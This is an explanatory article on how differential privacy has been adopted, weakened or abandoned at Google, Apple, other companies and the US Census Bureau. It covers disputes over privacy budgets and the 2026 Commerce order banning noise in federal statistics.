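Google tested each private model on real users against the model it would replace. The table gives some results from Xu and colleagues. An n-gram model, the older kind, predicts from counts of short word sequences.

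| Private next-word model | Model it replaced | Change in how often users picked a suggestion | Change in how often a suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany) | n-gram | +8.28% | +12.49% |
| Italian (Italy) | n-gram | +3.98% | +9.86% |
| English (US) | neural, no differential privacy | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | neural, no differential privacy | +0.18% | +0.29% |
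| English (India) | neural, no differential privacy | +0.19% | +0.40% |

The large gains in Germany and Italy come from replacing an old kind of model with a neural network, so they are weak evidence of how much privacy worsens a model. The last three rows are more informative, and their differences are close to zero. They still do not isolate the effect of the noise, since the private models also benefited from public pretraining and other improvements. A non-private model with the same improvements might have done better. But a product team deciding whether to launch cares mainly whether the new keyboard is worse than the current one, and it was not noticeably worse.

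Gboard also uses language models to rank candidate words as someone types. With private versions of these models in seven languages or regional variants, users corrected 0.7–2% fewer words and typed 0.3–0.8% faster.

Google does not use the method throughout Gboard. The proofreading feature uses a large language model, and Xu and Zhang say that training such models on phones strains the computing and communication capacity of federated learning. Google instead trains small models privately, uses them to select the synthetic examples that most resemble what people type, and trains the large model on those examples.

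### RAPPOR

Google's earlier system for collecting usage data, RAPPOR, did not last. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) built it for the Chrome browser using randomised response, in which each user's computer randomised its own report before sending it. One aim was to find malicious software that changed people's homepages without permission.

Each day, about 14 million users who had agreed to share statistics sent reports. A homepage had to appear in roughly 14,000 of their reports before the analysis could detect it. Out of 8,616 candidate addresses, the analysis found 31 unexpected homepages, which helped identify the most widespread hijackers but not rare ones.

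Other engineers wanted to use RAPPOR to answer harder questions. *Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reviews three years in which dozens of engineers used it for hundreds of purposes. In a substantial fraction of cases, they got no useful signal, partly because of noise. With a billion reports, the typical error is at least on the order of the square root of that number, about 32,000, and in practice about ten times that. A million people sharing a pattern is then only about three times the error, so the pattern is easy to miss among thousands of candidates.

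Engineers also found RAPPOR hard to set up and its results hard to interpret. They could not look through individual reports for something unexpected, and their usual tools did not work with the data. A more accurate method of adding noise would not have solved these problems.

In Kochi (2018), *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, a Chrome developer stopped using RAPPOR to measure two web features because the team was using UKM, another Chrome metrics system, instead. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, later deleted the documentation in *Remove Rappor docs* because RAPPOR "no longer exists in Chromium". Neither change explains why Chrome abandoned the whole system, but the complaints in *Prochlo* are a plausible reason. The idea survived at Apple and Microsoft, which collect some data after users' devices add noise to it.

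### Companies that did without it

Few companies have specialists like Google's or as many users. For *Lessons Learned* (2023), Garrido, Liu and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at nine companies that had not deployed differential privacy. Nineteen analysed data or built data systems, and five were data stewards, who decide which analysts may see which datasets. Most of the analyst interviews were video calls of about an hour, held between November 2021 and August 2022.

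Ten of the analysts and all five stewards worked for the same corporation, so the results may reflect that company better than industry in general. Most interviewees did not know about differential privacy until the researchers explained it, so their answers are good evidence of how they worked but weaker evidence of how they would react to noisy results in practice.

Analysts said informally that they would need results to be about 98% accurate on average, and none would accept less than 95%. Those who investigated product defects or prepared financial figures often needed exact numbers. One analyst feared adding noise because "you are not allowed to be wrong" in a job where pay depends on performance.

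A single count can often meet a 98% target. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is about 14 people, which is 2% of a group of 700, and many business datasets are far larger. Repeated queries are harder to protect. The analysts averaged about 50 database queries a week, and roughly 30% of these were for totals, averages or similar summaries. If an analyst ran 15 such queries a week on the same data at ε = 0.1 each, basic composition would give a total ε of 1.5 after one week and 18 after twelve. The company would have to accept a weak privacy guarantee, add more noise or limit the queries.

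The other 70% of queries mostly retrieved individual records, which differential privacy is designed to hide. Analysts looked at records to find faulty entries, clean the data and diagnose failing models. Several doubted that they could write a useful analysis without seeing the data. A more accurate algorithm would not solve this problem. Garrido and colleagues recommend improving data quality so that analysts have less need to inspect individual values.

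Missing skills and inadequate tools were separate obstacles. The stewards were not trained to run an analyst's program on data the analyst was not allowed to see. None of the open-source tools the researchers compared had every feature a company would need, and many let analysts keep querying the data after they had used up the privacy budget. One company struggled to find outside partners who could set up a system. Another considered differential privacy but concluded that it "was more expensive than doing nothing". It instead put conventionally anonymised data on a secure system that restricted downloads and access.

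There was also little demand for differential privacy, and no customer or regulator in the study was asking for a particular ε. The stewards wanted to comply with data protection law, and their companies believed that removing names and blurring details such as locations was enough. They worried more about leaks and employees misusing data than about what statistics might reveal.

Even so, most analysts liked the idea of using noisy summaries, available without the usual approval, to check whether a dataset was worth requesting. Analysts at the large companies typically waited one to two weeks for access to a dataset, and a first request for data held in another country could take nine months. Some needed only summaries and might never have to request the full data. However, none of the companies had tried this, and their lawyers might have insisted on the same approvals anyway.

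### Making it usable inside a large company

Desfontaines spent four years working on anonymisation at a company that had specialists. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a query engine that adds noise automatically and lets analysts write queries much as they did before. Such tools were not enough on their own, because engineers also needed rules and training. A large company can spread the cost of the tools, rules and training over many projects.

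Desfontaines recommends a sensible default for ε, so that people don't have a long argument about it for every project and can spend their time on the few where the default does not work. Even then, raising ε is often the wrong response. A team that wants figures for every minute may need only hourly ones, and an hourly total usually covers more people, so the same noise distorts it less.

Engineers found it difficult to get used to the idea of a privacy budget. Encrypted files stay encrypted when stored together, but privacy losses add up, so correcting a mistake and publishing the figures again uses up more of the budget. Desfontaines advises teams to test thoroughly before publication and keep some of the budget in reserve.

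Strict accounting of the privacy budget also conflicts with how people develop a data release. People want to check that noisy figures are usable before agreeing to publish them, which usually takes several trials on the real data. In principle, each trial that influences the final choice should count towards the budget. Desfontaines considers this unworkable and suggests counting automatic tuning but not manual experiments. This makes the formal guarantee somewhat less complete, but engineers will follow the process.

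### When exact data is still available

Google also tried to get other companies to use noisy data through a set of web advertising tools called the Privacy Sandbox. It had planned for them to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. One tool, Attribution Reporting, measured whether advertisements led to actions such as purchases. Another, Private Aggregation, produced totals across websites. Both added random noise to their reports.

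Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire both tools and eight others, citing low adoption and industry feedback about their "expected value" (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). It had already decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, so advertisers could continue to use detailed data about individuals and had little reason to rebuild their systems around noisy reports.

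Google did not cite noise as a reason in the announcement, and noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Google also retired IP Protection, which was meant to hide users' network addresses and did not depend on noisy statistics. Competition policy also shaped the project. AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox* reports that on the same day, the UK's competition regulator released Google from its commitments about the Sandbox.

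Still, the case supports a broader explanation that companies accept differential privacy when it lets them use data that would otherwise be off limits, and resist it when it reduces the accuracy of data they already have. Many of the analysts whom Garrido and colleagues interviewed welcomed noisy previews of datasets they could not yet see, but some objected to noise in analyses for which they already had exact data.

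Public data releases fit this explanation too. Desfontaines keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which includes statistics on people's movements that Google and Facebook published during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a LinkedIn service that lets marketers ask about users who engage with their content. Without differential privacy, these companies might have released no data at all. The list probably overstates the share of uses that are public releases, because companies have more reason to describe these than internal uses.

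The prospect of access to new data does not always persuade a company to adopt differential privacy. The company that found differential privacy more expensive than doing nothing might also have gained faster access to sensitive data, but the set-up costs deterred it.

Gboard is a more important exception, because Google did not need differential privacy to use the data. It had already trained keyboard models on users' text through federated learning alone. In the United States, Brazil and India, models trained with differential privacy replaced ordinary neural networks that were already working well. Google accepted the added noise once tests showed that typing quality would hardly change. The 2023 rule then required differential privacy for the launch of any new Gboard language model, so product teams could no longer drop it to gain a little accuracy.

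## How disputes over the privacy budget changed what adoption meant

A team that has to use differential privacy, as Gboard's now does, can still reduce the loss of accuracy by raising the privacy budget, ε, and adding less noise. Any organisation can give up much of the protection this way and still truthfully say that it uses differential privacy.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for randomised response, in which a random device reverses each person's true yes-or-no answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The table compares four values of ε. The error column assumes that about half the population would truthfully answer yes, and the last column assumes that 1% of the population has the trait in question.

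| ε | e^ε | Answers reversed | Error compared with an ordinary survey | Chance that someone who reports "yes" has the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 3.7 | 2.2 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 8.4 | 1.3 times | 6.9% |
| 8.9 | 7,300 | 1 in 7,300 | the same | 98.7% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 1 in 8.9 million | the same | 99.999% |

The factor e^ε limits every differentially private method, apart from the small allowance for δ, but the other columns apply only to randomised response. With ε = 2, the survey's error grows by about a third, and respondents can still plausibly deny their answers. With ε = 8.9, the value for Gboard's first private Spanish model, randomised response would reverse so few answers that it would hardly differ from an ordinary survey. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, warn that a careless implementation provides "privacy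 mostly in name".

### What researchers found in Apple's software

*Differential privacy, part 3*, an article by the digital rights group Access Now, describes Apple as the first big company to use differential privacy to market its products. In June 2016, Apple announced that its next operating systems would use the technique to learn which new words people typed and which emoji they chose. Apple said it would do this "without compromising individual privacy", according to Digital Trends. Each device would add noise to its reports before sending them, so people would not have to trust Apple with their real data. But Apple did not publish the value of ε, the privacy budget.

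Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the settings by taking the software apart. They decompiled it, traced it while it ran, edited its configuration files and inspected the reports it prepared for Apple. Each item in a report had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in line with academic research. However, a device could send several items a day, and privacy losses add up. The settings allowed two new words at ε = 2 each, ten links to content inside apps at ε = 1 each, one emoji at ε = 1 and one search at ε = 1:

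2 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 1 + 1 = 16 per day

The Mac software did not yet collect the links, so a Mac could actually use at most 6 a day, compared with 14 for an iPhone.

The budget's daily renewal mattered more than its daily total. The software topped up the budget every 24 hours and carried over any unused part. If a person went 20 days without using emoji and then typed 20 of them in ten languages, the software would report all 20 within two days. At an ε of 6 a day, a Mac's total could reach 180 in a month, and it could keep growing without a cap for as long as the person used the computer.

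Apple could also change the settings without telling anyone. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues saw the permitted daily privacy loss rise by at least 29. AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says* suggests this was probably normal pre-release testing, but users had no way to tell.

The researchers also praised Apple for using differential privacy at all and for making the system hard to abuse. For example, if someone edited the settings to give an item an ε above 2, the software effectively kept that item out of the reports.

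Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, was harsher. 9to5Mac reports that he told *Wired* that an ε of 14 per day was "relatively pointless". In his example, a person with a one-in-a-million medical condition uploads data from Apple's Health app. After one day, Apple's analysts could be about 50% sure that the person had the condition, and after two days almost certain. The arithmetic is correct, because e^14 is about 1.2 million, enough to turn odds of one in a million into slightly better than even.

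But the example assumes that the whole day's budget goes on reports about that condition. In the Mac settings that Tang and colleagues found, health records had their own budget of two a week, at ε = 1 each. Two such records could raise the chance from one in a million to about seven in a million. Reaching McSherry's total ε of 14 would take seven weeks. Since the budget kept renewing, his conclusion would still hold eventually, but much later than he suggested.

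Apple replied that the researchers had misunderstood the system. It objected that they had added up the ε values for different kinds of data, which it said it does not link. It also said that it does not build profiles of people over time, that it discards IP addresses and that people choose whether to take part.

This reply is fairly convincing for unrelated data, such as emoji and health records, but less so for repeated reports about the same thing. It also requires users to trust Apple's handling of the reports, although Apple added noise on the device so that they wouldn't need to. Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* that if Apple reliably removes everything that links reports to a person, it could collect the true data and mostly do without the noise.

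### What Apple published and what it does now

After the dispute, Apple released its settings in *Differential Privacy*, a short technical overview for iOS 11 and the matching Mac system. It gives an ε of 4 for each report about emoji, typed words or websites, and 2 for each report about which types of health data people edit. A device sends at most one or two reports of each kind per day. Two reports a day about typed words add up to an ε of 8 per day and 56 per week.

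Disclosure did not bring stricter settings. The version that Tang and colleagues studied let a Mac report one emoji a day at ε = 1. The version that Apple documented kept the daily limit but raised ε to 4.

The overview also lists safeguards that ε does not measure. Reports carry no identifier, Apple does not store IP addresses, and users can read the reports their devices send. Apple deletes the data after a fixed period, which is three months according to Access Now and 18 months according to one version of the overview.

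Apple has since extended differential privacy to other products. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) lists a Photos feature with ε = 1, a much stricter setting than the keyboard's. In April 2025, Apple described newer uses in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, including Genmoji, which creates emoji from written requests. Apple polls randomly selected devices for whether a certain phrase has been used on them, and the devices sometimes send a random answer instead of the true one. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can detect it.

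Apple also uses the technique to make synthetic emails for improving its text features. A language model writes many emails on different topics. Apple turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent real emails and reports, with noise, which embedding is closest. Apple then uses the synthetic emails selected most often to test or train its models. The real emails never leave the device.

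The method gives Apple information about private emails that Apple says it would not otherwise collect, so here too differential privacy gives a company access to new data. But the April 2025 article doesn't give ε, the number that determines the strength of the mathematical guarantee, for Genmoji or for the synthetic emails. Apple had also omitted this number before the dispute over its hidden settings eight years earlier.

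### Why equal values of ε can protect people differently

Apple's ε of 4 for emoji applies to a single report. Khavkin and Toch cite an internal Microsoft policy on training machine-learning models that also uses an ε of 4, but as a limit on each user's total over six months. A person who sends Apple one emoji report a day for six months reaches a total ε of about 730 under basic composition.

This comparison still leaves out whom the noise protects people from. Apple's noise protects them from Apple itself, while private training of a model usually protects them only from those who use the finished model, since the company that trains it holds the original data. An ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the privacy unit, how often the budget renews, and whom the noise is meant to protect the data from.

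Two of Google's data releases show how much the period covered by ε matters. Desfontaines's blog, *Ted is writing things*, gives an ε of 2.64 for Google's reports on people's movements during the pandemic and an ε of 2 for its statistics on transport in cities. The first value covers one person's data for a day, while the second covers a week. For someone whose data Google uses every day, the ε for the pandemic reports reaches about 18.5 over a week. That allows the person's data to make a result up to about 100 million times as likely, compared with 7.4 times for the transport statistics.

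A budget that never renews has its own weaknesses. Access Now examined RAPPOR, which Google once used in Chrome, and found that its budgets were permanent. For most of the 135 measurements, a single report had an ε of 2.04, and all reports of the same value combined could not exceed 4.39. But each measurement had a separate budget, even when two revealed the same fact. For instance, when a website showed a banner and the user dismissed it, Chrome could report the site's address twice, under two budgets. Apple avoided this problem by giving each category of related data a single budget, but lost much of the benefit by renewing it.

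### Does a large ε protect anyone?

Paul Francis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, thought the critics had concluded too much from Apple's numbers. His paper *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* argues that an ε of 6 or 14 does not show whether anyone could identify a person in the data, because it limits the worst possible case and the real risk may be far lower. His group once collected usage statistics from more than 13,000 volunteers with ε = 1, and concluded that it could have gathered far more from each person without coming close to identifying anyone. He also believed that a strict setting would have made Apple's data useless.

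Access Now partly agreed. It judged that Apple's system gave users strong protection in practice, because Apple removed identifiers and analysed the reports only in bulk. But it criticised Apple for advertising a mathematical guarantee that became weaker every day.

Gadotti and colleagues measured how much an observer could learn about users from noisy emoji reports. They simulated 150,000 users who preferred one of six emoji skin tones to varying degrees. The observer knew how popular each emoji was in general and received one report per user per day, with Apple's ε of 4. A random guess at a user's preferred tone would be right 17% of the time. The observer guessed correctly for about 29% of users after a week and about 64% after 180 days.

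The observer did far worse than the formal limit allows. A week of reports has a total ε of 28, which allows a result to become about 1.4 trillion times as likely, yet the observer did only moderately better than chance. After 180 days the total is 720, which allows a factor of e^720, a number with more than 300 digits, but the observer was still wrong about a third of users. To this extent the experiment supports Francis.

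But some users were at higher risk than the average suggests. After 90 days, the observer was right about every user in the 5% of cases where the method was most confident. These users tended to use emoji with a skin tone often and nearly always chose the same tone. The noise also protected users less over time. On a score where 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.37 after a week, compared with 0.86 when the observer saw the true emoji. After 180 days, the two scores were 0.88 and 0.99.

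The experiment assumes that the observer can link reports from the same person, which Apple says it prevents. Many of the simulated users may also have had stronger habits than real people, although the method worked well on Twitter data from frequent users of such emoji. However, a better method could reveal more.

A large ε can still come with useful protection, but nobody can know how much without testing. A small ε limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. An organisation that chooses a very large ε gives up this advantage and is in much the same position as a developer who relies on LoRA, which also resists known attacks but provides no useful guarantee.

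### How organisations choose ε

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who had put differential privacy into practice and found no consensus on the right ε, or even on how to choose it. Six years later, Khavkin and Toch compared 42 deployments with 81 academic papers. The table gives the median ε for each group and the number of cases with each kind of justification.

| | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic papers (81) |
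|---|---|---|---|
| Median ε | 2.7 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| No justification | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Unsupported justification | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Common practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Balance of privacy and accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed target for privacy or accuracy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy, law or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the companies' ε values apply to a limited period, such as a day or a month, while a government often publishes its statistics once, so the companies' lower median does not necessarily mean that they protect people better. A company that uses an ε of 2.7 per day passes the government median on the third day. The low academic values are also weak evidence of how much protection people need, since three-quarters of the papers gave no justification for their values or an unsupported one.

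Accuracy clearly influences the choice of ε. Nine companies weighed accuracy against privacy, and some of those with fixed targets started from the largest error they could accept. Khavkin and Toch also found higher values of ε where each device adds its own noise, as Apple's devices do, than where a central organisation adds noise to a total. Organisations seem to accept a larger ε there to offset the extra loss of accuracy. Overhead can therefore weaken a protection without stopping an organisation from adopting it, and a count of adopters would not show this.

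Some adopters base their choice of ε on earlier deployments. Israel's Ministry of Health used earlier releases as a benchmark when it aimed for a total ε below 10 for its data on births. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) defends an ε of about 13.4 for medical data partly by citing the US census and an ε of about 8 for Apple's keyboard. In Apple's overview, 8 is the total for two reports about typed words in one day, which is a poor benchmark for a model trained on medical records. The paper's better argument is that with ε below 1, its predictions were typically no better than chance. But that result doesn't make 13.4 a strong guarantee, and it is a reason to doubt whether differential privacy suits the task.

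### What a public registry can fix

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public registry where organisations would disclose their ε and other choices. Six years later, in September 2025, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan announced it in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, with collaborators including Oblivious, a privacy start-up that had built the first prototype. The most basic entries describe only the data and its purpose. More detailed ones add ε and the privacy unit, and the fullest also explain how privacy losses accumulate over time and why the organisation made its choices.

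In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025), the same researchers tested a version of the registry with 21 deployments on 16 practitioners recruited through their professional contacts. Fourteen had doctorates, so the results reflect the views of specialists. Participants rarely judged ε without considering the privacy unit. One noted that a guarantee for each day's data eventually becomes "vacuous" if someone can observe a person over time. Several wanted to use the registry to persuade lawyers and managers in their own organisations, who would be reassured that others had already used differential privacy.

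Participants also saw reasons for companies not to register. An entry takes time to write, and it may attract criticism, give a regulator something to use against the company, or reveal that the company collects sensitive data. One participant feared that organisations with weak settings would not register because the comparison would embarrass them. In that case, the registry would make typical practice look stricter than it is.

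Two participants worried that people would copy whatever was popular, even if it was a poor choice. This already happens without a registry. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that scattered figures from blogs and shared spreadsheets are becoming "de facto benchmarks" for engineers. In this draft, which the US standards agency NIST published, they propose that NIST host a voluntary registry with editors who check the entries. They expect it to help the public ask why one system lacks a protection that similar systems have. According to OpenDP's *References and resources*, the group was still revising the draft in March 2026. A timeline by Gary Howarth of NIST listed the launch for about August.

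A registry entry stating the privacy unit and renewal period would have settled much of the Apple dispute at the start. Anyone could have added up the daily values, and Tang and colleagues would not have had to reverse-engineer the software to find them. Regular updates would also reveal when a company raised its ε without announcing it.

Checking that an entry is true is harder. Tang and colleagues could examine Apple's software because it ran on their own computers. When a company adds the noise on its servers, outsiders usually cannot inspect the process and have to rely on what the company reports.

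Publishing ε does not reduce the overhead that led an organisation to choose a large value. If a smaller value would ruin its results, the organisation still has to collect more data, ask for less detail, find a better algorithm or accept a weak privacy guarantee. Internal rules can at least stop each team from making that choice alone, as Microsoft's six-month limit on total ε does. If a rule required only that teams use differential privacy, a team could comply with an ε of 16.

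## How the US census adopted random noise and then banned it

Unlike Apple, the US Census Bureau announced its privacy budget and let outsiders examine trial results before it released detailed statistics from the 2020 census. Anyone could see how the planned noise would change their own town's figures, and many people objected. In June 2026, less than five years after the first noisy figures came out, the department that oversees the Bureau banned noise from all its statistics.

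### A duty to publish and a duty of confidentiality

States use census figures to draw voting districts, and governments use them to distribute money, so the Census Bureau has to publish a lot of detail. It must also keep individual answers confidential. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) points out that federal law makes it a crime to publish anything that would let a reader identify what a particular person or business reported.

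Confidentiality is hardest to keep in small areas. A census block, the smallest area with published figures, often has only a few dozen residents. If one of them is the only person of a certain age and sex, any table about that group describes only that person.

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping. It exchanged the records of some households, especially ones that stood out in their neighbourhood, with those of similar households elsewhere. In 2010, the two households in each swap had the same number of adults and children, so every block kept its true population, though its figures for race or exact age might be wrong. The Bureau never revealed what share of households it swapped, because that figure could have helped an attacker.

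### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

Swapping left most records in place, on the assumption that nobody could work back from the published tables to individual people. But combining tables can reveal a person's details. If they show that a block has three residents, two women and a man, and that the average age is 40 overall and 33 among the women, then the man must be 54.

The Bureau had published about 150 billion figures from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each resident. Its researchers took about 6 billion of them and used a computer to search for individual records that would produce those figures. This produced a list of all 309 million residents with their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When the researchers compared the list with the confidential originals, 46% of the records were exactly right, and 71% were right if ages could be off by a year.

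The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them with commercial databases that included names. They correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. They estimated that an attacker with better outside data could identify up to 179 million.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota argued in 2022 that most of this success was luck. On a large block, a guess such as "a 35-year-old woman" will often match somebody. They simulated an attacker who drew ages and sexes at random and gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block. These guesses would have matched about 41% of the time, close to the Bureau's 46%. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

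The Bureau answered this in a 2023 paper by John Abowd, its former chief scientist, and colleagues. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, the published tables allowed only one solution, so an attacker could be certain that every rebuilt record was right. Those blocks included 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one around them. An attacker could infer their answers with 95% accuracy, while Ruggles and Van Riper's guessing strategy would be wrong about all of them.

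This reply is convincing for people who stand out, and the law protects them as much as anyone else. But they were about 1% of the population, and an attacker would learn their race or ethnicity, which is often no secret. The figure of 179 million therefore overstates the likely harm. There is also little public evidence of malicious attacks. Desfontaines says in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that demographers admitted to routinely reconstructing records and that political operatives did so to draw districts in their party's favour, but calls the second point an "open secret" and does not name anyone.

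### What the Bureau chose for 2020

The Bureau considered making its older methods stricter. Abowd and colleagues reported that swapping more households failed to stop the attack if the data stayed about as accurate as under differential privacy. Suppression, or withholding risky figures, stopped it only partly and removed so much data that states could not have used the rest to draw legal voting districts. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than any other method that prevented the attack. This comparison comes from people who built or favour the system, but critics have not produced an alternative that is as accurate and as safe.

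The Bureau's program added noise to counts at every level, from the whole country down to the block. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative or fractional and the block counts added up to the county and state totals. It kept each state's total population exact, so the noise could not affect how many seats a state has in Congress.

The final privacy budget for the redistricting data was ε = 19.61, which *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) tries to interpret. Of this, 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. A trial version in April 2021 had used 12.2, and the Bureau raised the budget after users asked for more accuracy. An ε of 19.61 allows a person's data to make some result up to about 330 million times as likely. That is a very weak formal limit, but the budget covers every figure in the release at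 every geographic level, and an attacker would have to combine many of them to approach that limit.

*A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) finds that the Bureau overestimated the privacy loss from a later, more detailed set of 2020 tables. Those tables therefore protect privacy somewhat better than the official figures indicate, and the Bureau added more noise than its announced guarantee required. Earlier attempts at exact accounting had required too much computation.

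### What data users objected to

As with any noisy count, the figures for small places were the least accurate, and the adjustments afterwards added bias. When the program turned negative counts into zeros, it raised the average count in empty or nearly empty places, and because the totals had to match, it had to lower counts elsewhere.

Some results were absurd. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the census listed 14 people as living on a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river. The Bureau advised people to ignore figures for single blocks and combine blocks into larger areas, where much of the noise cancels out.

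People who draw voting districts had a more serious complaint. Districts must have nearly equal populations, and swapping had left the Bureau's count of each block's population unchanged. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the April 2021 trial data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas. Other researchers found that the errors disproportionately affected rural and non-white populations.

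Besides raising ε, the Bureau tuned its program for redistricting. It required that in groups of blocks with about 500 residents, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group be within five percentage points of the 2010 figure at least 95% of the time. Defenders pointed out that the census has larger errors from other causes. The Bureau's check found that the 2020 count had missed about 5% of Hispanic residents.

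Alabama sued in March 2021 to block the use of differential privacy, with support from 16 other states. *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), from Georgetown CCF, a health policy centre, reports that a court denied the request in June, Alabama dropped the case, and the Bureau released the data in August. States then used the noisy figures to draw their districts.

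America First Legal, a group co-founded by senior Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued again in 2025 and demanded new census results. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the judges found that the suit came too late. The group filed a revised case, which challenges a different statistical technique.

### Order 216-26

The opponents got what they wanted from the executive branch. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, which covers all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that measures the national economy. The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), ranks the ways of protecting data:

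1. Coarsening is the preferred method for every product. It means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or by combining small groups.
2. Suppression is a last resort. Agencies may use it only if the law rules out coarsening or if coarsening would largely ruin a statistic's accuracy or usefulness.
3. Agencies may not use noise infusion for any product.

The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset, which would not obviously include swapping. But the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau cannot return to the swapping it used in 2010. The last redistricting data without noise date from 1980. They had much less detail on race and geography, according to Georgetown CCF, and did not show how many residents were old enough to vote.

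The department defends the ban mainly on grounds of accuracy. The order makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective", and a spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate noise had "undermined confidence in the department's products". The spokesperson did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Still, public trust is a reasonable concern, because the agency had reported residents at the bottom of a river. Brookings' *What's the noise?* notes that supporters also find the older methods easier to understand. If a table rounds to the nearest ten, readers know that each figure is off by at most five.

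But rounding introduces errors too. A count rounded to the nearest ten is typically off by about 2.9 people, about the same as with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Unlike noise, rounding gives no privacy guarantee. If an attacker knows that a group has 14 members, or 15 if it includes a certain neighbour, they can tell whether the neighbour belongs by checking whether the published figure is 10 or 20.

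The order does not override the confidentiality laws, so the Bureau has to meet the same legal standard with fewer methods. Critics therefore expect less usable data, weaker protection or both. Abowd told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) cites Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people and even county figures may be hard to publish. Schools that plan using counts of children at each age might get only five- or ten-year age groups. The association says even some critics of the 2020 system have serious concerns about the ban.

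Many critics also believe that the motive was political. Dwork and her co-signers write that the order fulfils a promise by the architects of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the Trump administration. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director. The group had complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census included a citizenship question. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the budget office is now reviewing proposals to add such a question.

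That quotation is good evidence of what one influential group wanted, but it does not prove why the department acted. Census officials deny any political aim. In *A New Threat to Economic Data*, Goldschlag opposes the ban but thinks the administration probably wanted more precise figures. The department made the motive harder to judge by issuing the order without public comment and with little explanation.

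### Breweries in a small county

Goldschlag illustrates the problem with County Business Patterns, a yearly publication on employment by industry and county that has used noise since its 2007 edition. Suppose a small county has a single brewery. Publishing the exact number of brewery workers would illegally reveal how many people that company employs. If there are two breweries, each owner could subtract their own staff from the total to learn the size of their competitor's. If there are more than two and the agency still withholds the figure to be safe, someone who wants to open a brewery there knows less about the market and may decide not to.

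The agency could add noise and publish an approximate figure for the county. Goldschlag writes that it might otherwise be able to publish only a statewide total.

Dwork extends the example to show that coarsening can fail to protect the businesses as well. The county now has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes no figure for any single business, only totals for pairs of them. With some invented numbers, the tables might look like this:

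| | Brewing | Bottling | All beer businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | withheld | withheld | 17 |
| South Bend | withheld | withheld | 28 |
| County | 32 | 13 | 45 |

These totals fit many combinations of figures. But suppose the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned, and another table shows that publicly owned beer businesses employ 20 people. The other two businesses must then employ 45 − 20 = 25. Adding the North Bend total to the brewing total gives 17 + 32 = 49, which counts the North Bend brewery's workers twice and the workers at those other two businesses once. The North Bend brewery therefore has (49 − 25) / 2 = 12 workers, and the other three figures follow by subtraction.

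An agency could prevent this by withholding one more total. But with thousands of overlapping tables, it is hard to find every dangerous combination, and each additional total withheld makes the publication less useful. The reconstruction of the 2010 census used the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale.

### What has changed since the order

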